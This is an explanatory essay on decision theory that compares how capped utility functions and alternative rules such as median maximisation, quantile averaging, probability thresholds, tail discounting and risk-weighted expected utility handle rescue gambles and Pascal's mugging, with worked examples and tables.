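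A limit on value is more plausible for one person's extra years than for other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for the classic defence of a limit on the value of a longer life, although they are sceptical of it. Later years might repeat earlier ones, and a person might run out of things they want to do. These reasons don't apply when the next life belongs to someone else. A stranger loses just as much by drowning whether the rescuers have already saved ten people or ten thousand. On the usual understanding of utilitarianism, improving n lives by a given amount is n times as good as improving one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that adding a concern for equality, or priority for the worst off, does not automatically create a limit.

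In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, Blair argues from introspection that each further improvement to an imagined utopia seems smaller than the last. Blair means this to cover both adding happy people and making one person happier, and contrasts it with valuing only the number of paper clips, in which case each added paper clip would improve the world by the same amount.

A commenter agreed that a single person might reach a point where every preference is satisfied, but wondered whether this intuition only reflects the way people get used to pleasures. The feeling that further lives matter less and less is open to stronger doubt, because it could come from a known bias. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes how people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but value the same life less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy, which Slovic calls incoherent.

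Someone who explains the cap by risk aversion can avoid all this by saying that every life counts equally. The difficulty is how cautious they must then be. Risk aversion usually matters less over many independent gambles, because the total becomes more predictable. But suppose the agent with k = 1,000 faces 100 rescues. In each, it can either save 5,000 people for certain or take an independent 99% chance of saving 10,000. If it always gambles, it will save about 990,000 people instead of 500,000, with less than a 1 in 10^70 chance of saving fewer than 500,000.

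The capped agent still refuses every gamble. Saving 500,000 people for certain leaves its utility about 7 × 10^−218 short of the maximum, while gambling every time leaves an expected shortfall of about 1.6 × 10^−200. The larger shortfall comes almost entirely from the chance that all or nearly all the rescues fail. The cap keeps the agent from chasing tiny chances of enormous gains, but it also makes the agent give up about 490,000 lives because of a far smaller chance of disaster. The axioms permit this preference, but it is hard to believe that anyone who values every life equally would endorse it.

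Beckstead and Thomas add that not every theory of risk aversion allows this explanation. In Lara Buchak's theory, utility describes only the outcomes, and a separate function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. A chance p of a prize N is worth r(p) · u(N). Since r(p) is above zero whenever p is, this product can grow without limit if u has no cap. In Buchak's theory, then, no amount of risk aversion makes an agent timid without a cap on utility, and such a cap is most naturally understood as a limit on how good outcomes can be.

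### Mennen's choice between two civilisations

Mennen defended the refusal itself as well as the agent's consistency, using the choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 3^^^3 happy lives and a gamble with a 99% chance of 3^^^^3 happy lives and a 1% chance of extinction. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Building a tower of 3^^^3 threes, using the result as the height of the next tower, and continuing for about 3^^^3 rounds gives 3^^^^3.

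Mennen expected people to choose the certain civilisation, and said that refusing the gamble is "the desirable behavior when large enough numbers are involved". Houshalter tentatively chose the gamble because it greatly increases the probability that a given human will live in the happy civilisation rather than elsewhere. Mennen replied that the lives in the example were meant to be all, or almost all, of the humans there are. Few or no humans would then live elsewhere, so Houshalter's reason no longer applies.

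Houshalter also thought we should always accept trades that help a larger number of people, however large the numbers already are. Mennen was confident that Houshalter would change this view on reflection, but said that defending this prediction would rely on Independence. If a 99% chance of a larger civilisation is always better than a smaller one for certain, Independence implies that a 98.01% chance of a still larger one is better than a 99% chance of the larger one. As with the devil's trades, enough such steps imply, by transitivity, that a tiny chance of a vast civilisation is better than the original one for certain. Houshalter can keep this view and consistently refuse long shots only by giving up Independence or transitivity.

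Mennen's answer doesn't support refusing at ordinary stakes. Mennen had also said that Houshalter's cap was too low, so the two may well agree about 1,000 lives and disagree only about populations too large to imagine.

### Rescuing people, creating them and risking everyone

Mennen's choice differs from a rescue because it involves extinction. It is also unclear whether Houshalter's original example is a rescue, since it mentions both saving 2,000 lives and a risk of losing 1,000 people. One commenter read the second option as creating people, and said that in a universe with 2,000 sentient beings, you would probably rather save 1,000 of them than create 2,000 more. The table separates three versions, with stakes large enough that the exponential agent with k = 1,000 refuses.

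| Version | Certain option | Gamble succeeds (99%) | Gamble fails (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: a flood traps 10,000 people | 5,000 survive and 5,000 die | all 10,000 survive | all 10,000 die |
| Creation: nobody exists yet | 5,000 happy people come to exist | 10,000 happy people come to exist | nobody comes to exist |
| Risking everyone: only 5,000 people exist | they live on | they live on and 5,000 more come to exist | all 5,000 die |

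The number of people is 5,000, 10,000 or zero in every version, so an agent whose utility depends only on that number must treat all the versions alike, though our judgements may differ between them.

The refusal is hardest to defend in the rescue case. If the rescuers would draw lots to choose whom to save, each trapped person has a 50% chance of surviving under the certain option and a 99% chance under the gamble. Whatever their attitude to risk, everyone in the water would want the rescuers to gamble.

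Choosing the certain option violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for some, then it is better overall. Kosonen shows that expected utility theory with a capped function conflicts with this principle when combined with total utilitarianism. Utilitarians often use Ex Ante Pareto to argue against rival theories, so the conflict is awkward for anyone who values each life equally and attributes the cap to risk aversion. If everyone knows in advance which 5,000 people the certain option would save, the principle does not apply, because those people would lose one percentage point of safety so that the others could gain 99. The utility function counts only survivors, so it ignores any special claim those 5,000 might have to the safe rescue.

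In the creation version, failure harms nobody because the people who would have existed never do, so refusing can't protect anyone from a loss. Someone might refuse because they think new happy lives matter less once there are enough of them, and the idea of limited value is most natural in this case.

When the gamble risks everyone, many people would refuse it even if their utility had no cap. They may object to endangering people who are alive for the sake of people who don't yet exist. They may also be thinking of later generations. Suppose the 5,000 would go on to have a million descendants, and adding another 5,000 people would not change that number. The certain option then gives 1,005,000 lives and the gamble an expected 999,900, so even an agent that maximises expected lives refuses. Mennen's stipulation that the totals include almost everyone seems to remove the second reason, but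 not the first.

### The pill experiment

*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) offers some evidence about how people respond to very small risks of catastrophe. It begins with an example from Kenneth Arrow. Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death. Continuity then implies that they would choose 5 cents with a small enough chance of death over 2 cents for certain, which Arrow admitted may sound "outrageous at first blush".

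In February 1998, Chanel and Chichilnisky emailed members of a French research centre in quantitative economics to ask whether, hypothetically, they would swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of them lethal, for a million francs (about €152,000). Of the 64 who answered, 33 refused. In January 2009, the researchers asked 57 of the original group and 63 new members, and 77 of the 120 refused. Among the 57 who answered both times, 12 switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had become parents or had more children between the two surveys. One person who switched to yes wrote that they took much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward.

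If utility were proportional to money, each refusal in 1998 would mean the person valued their life at more than €152 trillion, seven times the world's annual output. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that a capped function gives a more believable figure. With an exponential utility function for wealth and a scale of about $340,000, someone who values their life at $7 million is within about a billionth of the cap, so the largest risk of death they would accept for any sum is about one in a billion. These refusals resemble the capped agent's refusal to gamble with thousands of lives.

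Blasco and Chichilnisky also report that some subjects would not take a pill however small the probability of death, though they don't say how many. No increasing utility function explains this if death has a finite utility. As the risk shrinks towards zero, the gamble's expected utility approaches the utility of being alive and richer, which is higher than that of being alive without the money, so the person should accept once the risk is small enough. A capped agent would too. With 5,000 lives at stake and k = 1,000, it accepts a chance of doubling once the risk of failure is below about 0.67%.

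Giving death a utility of minus infinity would fit the answers but violate Continuity. Chanel and Chichilnisky prefer to replace Continuity with a condition that allows extreme responses to rare events. But the answers may reflect fear more than a stable preference. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when intense emotions are involved, people tend to focus on the bad outcome and not on how likely it is. In earlier experiments, described in *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) found that fear led some subjects to focus excessively on catastrophic events. Training in probability may not prevent this, since 84% of the subjects in the pill experiment had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

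The experiment is weak evidence about rescues. The question was hypothetical and came from a single research centre. More importantly, it asked people to weigh their own lives against money, which is worth less to someone who already has enough of it. Three subjects said the sum was not big enough. In a rescue, both the stake and the prize are other people's lives, so someone could turn down the pill for a million francs and still choose a 99% chance of saving 10,000 strangers over the certainty of saving 5,000.

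## Would a different decision rule remove the refusal?

Houshalter argues in *Against Expected Utility* that a utility function is "totally indifferent to probability". It gives saving 2,000 people the same score whether the chance is 99% or one in a quadrillion. Anyone who wants to disregard long shots therefore has to lower the score of the prize itself, which also makes the prize count for less when it is almost certain. Houshalter concludes that the problem is the decision rule, the only part that uses probabilities.

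A capped agent that could save s people for certain refuses every prize whose probability is below u(s)/U. This limit rises with s, but Houshalter wants one that stays the same at every stake, such as one in a million. If u(s)/U were one in a million for every s, saving a thousand people would have no more utility than saving one.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists have a similar objection to explaining caution by the shape of a utility function. Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves that if a concave utility function explains even slight caution about modest stakes, it also implies absurd caution about large ones.

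Suppose a woman would refuse a bet with an equal chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and her marginal utility never increases with wealth, she must also refuse a bet with an equal chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

1. Let r be the utility she would lose by losing $100 now. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 adds at most r.
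2. The last $100 of that gain adds at most 100/110 of it. So once she is $110 richer, losing $100 would cost her at most 10/11 of r.
3. She would refuse the bet at that level of wealth too, so the next $110 adds at most 10/11 of r, the $110 after that at most (10/11)² of r, and so on. However much she wins, the total gain is at most 11r.
4. In the other direction, each $110 she loses makes a further loss of $100 at least 10% worse. A loss of $1,000 therefore costs her at least 15r, which is more than any gain could make up for at even odds.

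She turns out to have a capped utility function, although the description of her never mentioned a cap.

In a companion paper, Rabin cites an older example from Bengt Hansson of a person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21. This person prefers the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 40% chance of winning, no matter how large the prize. Constant absolute risk aversion gives the exponential function, here with k at about $14.55, which puts the exact limit on the chance of winning at 38.2%.

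The theorem partly supports Houshalter by showing how hard it is for one curve to represent both how much people value outcomes and how they feel about risk. But the theorem depends on the woman refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility, which has no cap, accepts the bet once she has more than $1,100.

Some economists reply that expected utility theory doesn't require people to assign utilities to their total wealth. If the woman assigns utilities to gains and losses, measured from whatever wealth she has at the time, then step 3 fails. Her refusal after winning $110 concerns a new set of gains and losses, so we can't infer from it how she values larger prizes now. Others answer that this gives up expected utility theory, because the same final wealth can have different utilities depending on how much she had to start with.

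Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to theories that don't use expected utility. Replacing the decision rule may therefore not prevent extreme caution, so each alternative has to be tested.

### Maximising the median

Houshalter's first suggestion is to choose the option with the best median outcome. To find an option's median, we rank its possible outcomes from worst to best and add up their probabilities in that order until the total reaches one half. Armstrong's *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) develops the same idea.

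An agent that chooses by the median outcome accepts a 99% chance of saving 2,000 people over saving 1,000 for certain, because the gamble's median outcome is 2,000 people saved. It would do the same with a billion lives at stake. The median outcome of a long shot is that nobody is saved, so the agent refuses every mugger. It can also put a value on the St Petersburg game, where the median is between 2 and 4 coins if the prizes are 2, 4, 8 coins and so on.

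The cap makes no difference to a median maximiser, which only has to rank outcomes from worst to best. A utility function with a cap can give the same ranking as one without. Mennen pointed out that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether such an agent has unbounded preferences.

However, an agent following the median rule treats every chance above 50% as if it were certain. It accepts a 51% chance of doubling with a 49% risk of losing everyone, and it would risk 1,000 lives for a 51% chance of saving 1,001. It also makes the opposite mistake of ignoring chances below 50%, so it would rather save one person for certain than take a 49% chance of saving everyone on Earth. In Mennen's example, a button has a 49% chance of killing you and otherwise gives you $5. Under the median rule, you should press it if this is the only decision you will ever make.

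Houshalter argued for the median on the grounds that the best rule is the one that does best most often. The median does favor the option that does better more often when one of the two options is certain, but not in general. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely. Plan A saves 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 people in the three states, and plan B saves 2,000, nobody or 6,000. Plan B does better in two of the three states, but plan A has the higher median, 3,000 against 2,000.

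### Choosing a whole policy

A median maximiser that considers each gamble separately also fails when gambles are repeated. If someone keeps offering it a 99% chance of doubling the number of lives saved, it always accepts and almost certainly ends up saving nobody. Houshalter proposes that the agent instead choose a single policy for all its decisions. For example, an agent that starts with 1,000 lives would decide in advance how many doublings to take.

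| Doublings in the policy | People saved if all succeed | Chance that all succeed | Median number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 99% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1.02 million | 90.4% | 1.02 million |
| 68 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 50.5% | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 69 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 49.98% | 0 |

At 99% odds, the best policy is to take 68 doublings and refuse the 69th. No increase in the final prize would change this, because with 69 gambles the chance of saving anyone falls below one half. In practice, the agent would run out of people to save long before reaching the 69th gamble. At 90% odds, it would take six doublings, reach 64,000 people and refuse the seventh.

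The agent also has to stick to its policy. After 68 successes, a new 99% chance of doubling looks as good as the first one did, and if the agent reconsidered, it would accept. Houshalter wants the agent to choose its policy once because otherwise its decisions at different times would be inconsistent.

The rule handles ordinary risks more sensibly when it is applied to many decisions together. Suppose an agent following it faces 100 separate rescues, and in each can either save 5,000 people for certain or take an independent 51% chance of saving 5,001. If the agent considers each rescue alone, it gambles every time and saves about 255,000 people in total. If it considers them together, it gambles exactly once, for a median of 500,001 people saved. Armstrong points out that, more generally, the median tends to move closer to the mean over many independent decisions.

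His main example is the seat belt. Suppose each car journey carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident that a belt would prevent, and someone makes 400,000 journeys. The total risk is 33%, so under the median rule they should never wear a belt. Armstrong replies that people face many other small risks. If someone faces 3 million such risks, the rule requires precautions against all but about 690,000, which keeps their chance of an early death just below one half.

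That is still a terrible policy, so Armstrong adds injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and argues that an agent that keeps its total chance of any harm below one half will have a low chance of dying. Mennen objects that the agent has no reason to prefer a minor injury to death if both fall in the worse half of its outcomes. It also would not pay for house insurance, because losing the house puts it in the worse half with or without compensation.

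Mennen found a case in which the rule gives some weight to such risks. If you are very uncertain how well your life will go, a 49% chance of death lowers the median outcome to a life worse than about 98% of those in which you survive. But the rule protects you from the worst outcomes only to the extent that they affect the median.

The policy approach also changes how the agent responds to long shots. Suppose it can repeatedly give up saving one person for an independent one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million. If it expects only a few such offers, it refuses them all. If it expects 700,000, it accepts about 693,000 of them, just enough to make the chance of at least one success better than even, and refuses the rest. Armstrong thinks this is the right response, since enough long shots together make a success likely. But before the agent can answer the first offer, it has to estimate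 how many similar offers it will ever receive.

### Averaging several quantiles

In *Mean of quantiles*, Armstrong proposed a compromise between the median and the mean. The simplest version averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, which are the outcomes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the ranking.

With a 99% chance of doubling the stake, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile outcomes are all twice the stake, so the agent accepts. It also accepts a 51% chance, because the lower quartile is zero but the other two outcomes are twice the stake, which makes the average four-thirds of the stake. At 49%, only the upper quartile is above zero, so the agent accepts only if the prize is more than three times the stake. It refuses every gamble with less than a 25% chance of success.

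Using more quantiles makes the agent more sensitive to probability. With 99 of them, one at each percentage point, it needs slightly more than an even chance to accept a doubling, much like an agent that maximises the expected number of people saved. It also gives up one certain life for a 1.1% chance of saving 100 people. It ignores chances below 1%, but adding quantiles lowers that threshold, and Armstrong notes that the agent would pay the mugger once the threshold fell below Bostrom's 1 in 10 quadrillion.

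A commenter asked how to decide whether one compromise is better than another. Houshalter answered that the choice is partly subjective and depends on which distribution of outcomes we want. So the number of quantiles has to come from our judgements about gambles, just as k does for a capped agent. But the number of quantiles determines the smallest chance worth acting on at every stake.

### Ignoring small probabilities

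An agent can refuse long shots more directly by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, as Nicolas Bernoulli suggested. According to Beckstead and Thomas, recent defenders of this approach include Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019), who named it Nicolausian discounting. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the agent accepts a 99% chance of doubling at every stake and refuses Bostrom's mugger whatever the prize.

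*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post, tries to derive a threshold from the length of a life. Suppose that once a second for 60 years you accept an offer with a 1 in 10^21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. You would accept about 1.9 billion offers and still have less than a 2 in a trillion chance of ever winning. The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect the event to happen less than once across all the offers of that kind in your life. It acknowledges that this threshold is probably too high, because it would also rule out wearing seat belts.

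With a sharp threshold of this kind, a tiny change in probability can also reverse the decision. A commenter imagined someone who will live for 80 years and faces an event with near-infinite disutility. Under the rule, they should ignore the event if it happens on average every 80.01 years, but devote their life to preventing it if it happens every 79.99 years.

What the rule ignores also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. The same commenter supposed that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk is small enough to ignore, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is 63%.

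This problem can bring back the refusal of likely large gains. Suppose the agent can save 1 million people for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving nobody. If the gamble succeeds, it saves between 1.5 million and 2.5 million people, with every number in that range equally likely. There are about a million such numbers, so each has a probability of about one in a million. If the rule's threshold is 1 in 100,000, an agent that applies it literally ignores every success and counts only the failure, so it turns down a 99% chance of saving at least 1.5 million people.

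*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post that defends ignoring small probabilities, suggests first grouping outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. Each group may contain only payoffs within some tolerance of each other, such as a factor of ten. Otherwise the agent could combine a negligible chance of 10 million units with an equally small chance of 1 unit, and treat them as a single chance of about 5 million that is just likely enough to act on. The post acknowledges that this method fails for a gamble with two million equally likely payoffs, each 100 times the last, but expresses doubt that any theory can evaluate such a gamble sensibly.

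### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule differently. Their version, tail discounting, ranks a gamble's payoffs from worst to best and sets aside both tails. With a threshold ε, a payoff is in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below ε, and in the right tail if the chance of doing that well or better is below ε. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the remaining payoffs and uses the tails only to break ties.

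Dividing an outcome more finely no longer matters, because the agent considers the chance of getting at least a given payoff. In the gamble with a million possible successes, only the largest few numbers fall in the right tail, so the agent accepts.

But the agent also ignores small risks of disaster. With ε at 1 in 100,000, it would put 8 billion lives at a 1 in 200,000 risk to save one more person, even though the expected loss is about 40,000 lives. Capped agents don't make this mistake, because they weigh a small chance of losing everyone in proportion to its probability.

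The agent also becomes extremely sensitive to small differences in probability around the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity: a payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than a positive payoff with a probability above it. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the agent prefers a 1.0001 in 100,000 chance of saving one person to a 0.9999 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone on Earth. A capped agent with k = 1,000 prefers the second gamble because its expected utility is nearly a thousand times as high.

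Tail discounting also doesn't rule out all strange long shots. If value has no cap, the agent will give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize. Under the version that Beckstead and Thomas state precisely, a prize of about a billion lives is enough to outweigh a certain 1,000 lives. They see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes exactly the objectionable long shots, but they accept that a vague threshold might help.

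*Some thoughts on fanaticism* instead suggests a weight that falls gradually to zero as the probability approaches the threshold. This removes the sudden jump in weight but not threshold timidity, because an agent still prefers a chance with a tiny positive weight to one with zero weight, whatever the prizes are. The post accepts this as "more of a feature than a bug". If sufficiently small chances are worthless, an agent should prefer any chance that is worth something.

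### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, doesn't ignore any outcome. Its risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If a gamble's outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, its value is

u(x₁) + r(P₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, P₃ is the chance of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

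Suppose an agent weights a chance p of success by r(p) = p², and its utility equals the number of people saved. A 99% chance of saving 2,000 people is worth 0.9801 × 2,000, or about 1,960, so the agent prefers it to saving 1,000 for certain. It accepts a 99% chance of doubling the number saved, however large that number is, and refuses only when the chance of success is below about 70.7%.

Bostrom's mugger can still persuade an agent that squares probabilities, because the squared probability is never zero. The mugger just has to offer a larger prize. The agent gives a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion a weight of 1 in 10^32, so it would give up one certain life for a prize of more than 10^32 lives. An agent that maximised the expected number of people saved would do so for more than 10^16.

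Capping u protects the agent from the mugger but brings back the refusal, which starts at lower stakes than under expected utility. With the exponential function, k = 1,000 and r(p) = p², the agent refuses a 99% chance of doubling when more than about 3,897 lives are at stake, compared with 4,595 before.

Beckstead and Thomas consider offsetting the cap with a risk function that favours gambling, but they think it would make the agent too reckless in ordinary cases. With r(p) = √p, for example, the refusal begins only slightly higher, at about 5,291 lives, yet the same agent would risk 10 lives for a 26% chance of saving 20.

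Buchak sometimes allows r(p) to be zero for small values of p, although not in her formal theory. This would stop the mugger without a cap, but it amounts to ignoring small probabilities again.

### What Independence rules out

All these rules give up Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome never changes which of the two is better.

The agent with r(p) = p² has utility equal to the number of people saved. A storm approaching a town of 1,000 people has an 89% chance of missing it, in which case all 1,000 live. If it hits, the agent can save the 1,000 for certain or gamble on a 10 in 11 chance of saving 2,500 people, the town's 1,000 and 1,500 in other towns. If the gamble fails, everyone dies.

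| Plan if the storm hits | Possible results, seen in advance | Value in advance | Value once the storm has hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the town for certain | 1,000 saved, 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gamble | 2,500 saved, 10%; 1,000 saved, 89%; nobody saved, 1% | 995 | 2,066 |

In advance, the agent prefers the certain rescue, because that plan saves 1,000 people whatever happens. Once the storm hits, the agent prefers the gamble. The 89% chance that the storm misses is the same under both plans, but it changes which plan the agent ranks higher, which violates Independence.

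Someone can make money from this pattern. If the agent starts with the plan to gamble, it pays a dollar to switch to the certain rescue. If the storm then misses, it has paid for nothing, because the townspeople would have lived under either plan. If the storm hits, it pays another dollar to switch back, so it has spent two dollars to return to its original plan.

*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending expected utility, describes a similar trap with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, someone prefers saving 5 people if it lands heads to saving 15 if both tosses land heads. If the first toss lands heads, they would rather toss again for the 15. If they start with the plan to save 15 and pay a dollar for each change of plan, then half the time they pay two dollars to end up with the plan they started with.

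The standard reply is that the agent should choose a policy and keep to it. The agent pays the first dollar to switch, and if the storm hits, it refuses to pay the second to switch back. It therefore can't pay twice only to end up where it started. Armstrong argues that Independence is much less compelling for an agent that chooses a whole policy once, since avoiding this kind of loss was the main practical reason to accept it.

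This reply works, but it requires the agent to act against its current ranking. When the storm arrives, the agent values the gamble at 2,066 and the certain rescue at 1,000, yet it has to choose the rescue because of an outcome that had an 89% chance but didn't happen. The agent could instead foresee that it would change its mind, and so keep its first dollar. It would then be left with the plan it thought worse in advance, and would have a reason to pay someone to hold it to the better one.

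In the discussion of *Median utility rather than mean?*, Mennen argued that choosing policies doesn't remove the case for Independence, because agents care about outcomes, not policies. He gave an example in which the agent makes at most one decision. In scenario X, the agent chooses between outcomes A and B. In scenario Y, which is twice as likely, it has a 50% chance of getting the same choice and otherwise gets C. An agent that violates Independence might pay for A in X and for B in Y. Each outcome then has an overall probability of one third, but the agent could have had the same probabilities for free by choosing B in X and A in Y.

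An agent avoids this loss if it chooses its policy before it knows which scenario it is in. It then sees that the two policies give the same probabilities and doesn't pay. So the policy has to cover every situation the agent might have been in, as well as those still ahead. Mennen remarked that it is hard to work out how such a median maximiser would behave. If its choices are close enough to those of an agent that maximises uncapped expected utility, it might even pay the mugger.

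### From large stakes to particular probabilities

The table compares how the rules treat the same two gambles. In the last column, the agent starts with 1,000 lives and decides in advance how many 99% doublings to take. Utility equals the number of people saved except where the table gives a cap.

| Decision rule | A 99% chance of doubling, offered once | Chances it refuses whatever the prize, with 1,000 lives at stake | 99% doublings it takes as one policy |
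|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no cap | accepts at every stake | none | all |
| Expected utility, exponential cap with k = 1,000 | refuses above 4,595 lives | below 63% | 3 |
| Median | accepts at every stake | below 50% | 68 |
| Mean of three quartiles | accepts at every stake | below 25% | 137 |
| Mean of 99 percentiles | accepts at every stake | below 1% | 458 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 100,000 | accepts at every stake | below 1 in 100,000 | 1,145 |
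| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², no cap | accepts at every stake | none | all |

The rules that stop the mugger without a cap do not refuse a single 99% chance of doubling. They still refuse any gamble that would lower the chance of success slightly past some threshold, however much the prize grows. For the capped agent, that threshold depends on how many lives are at stake. The other rules set it at a fixed probability and refuse such gambles even when only one life is at stake.

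Houshalter would count this as progress, because he wanted an agent that ignores improbable prizes and still cares about large ones. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a reason to agree, since it says that some chances are too small to matter. The change also helps anyone whose main objection is to refusing 99% odds in a rescue, because with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the refusal happens only at probabilities for which most people have no firm intuitions.

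Beckstead and Thomas would reject a probability threshold because they object to any theory on which a slight drop in probability can outweigh every possible gain. They consider threshold timidity "both stronger and stranger than ordinary timidity". A capped agent that turns down a 99% chance of a larger gain is at least already sure of saving thousands of people, whereas an agent with a threshold turns down a chance of saving everyone on Earth for a slightly higher chance of saving one person.
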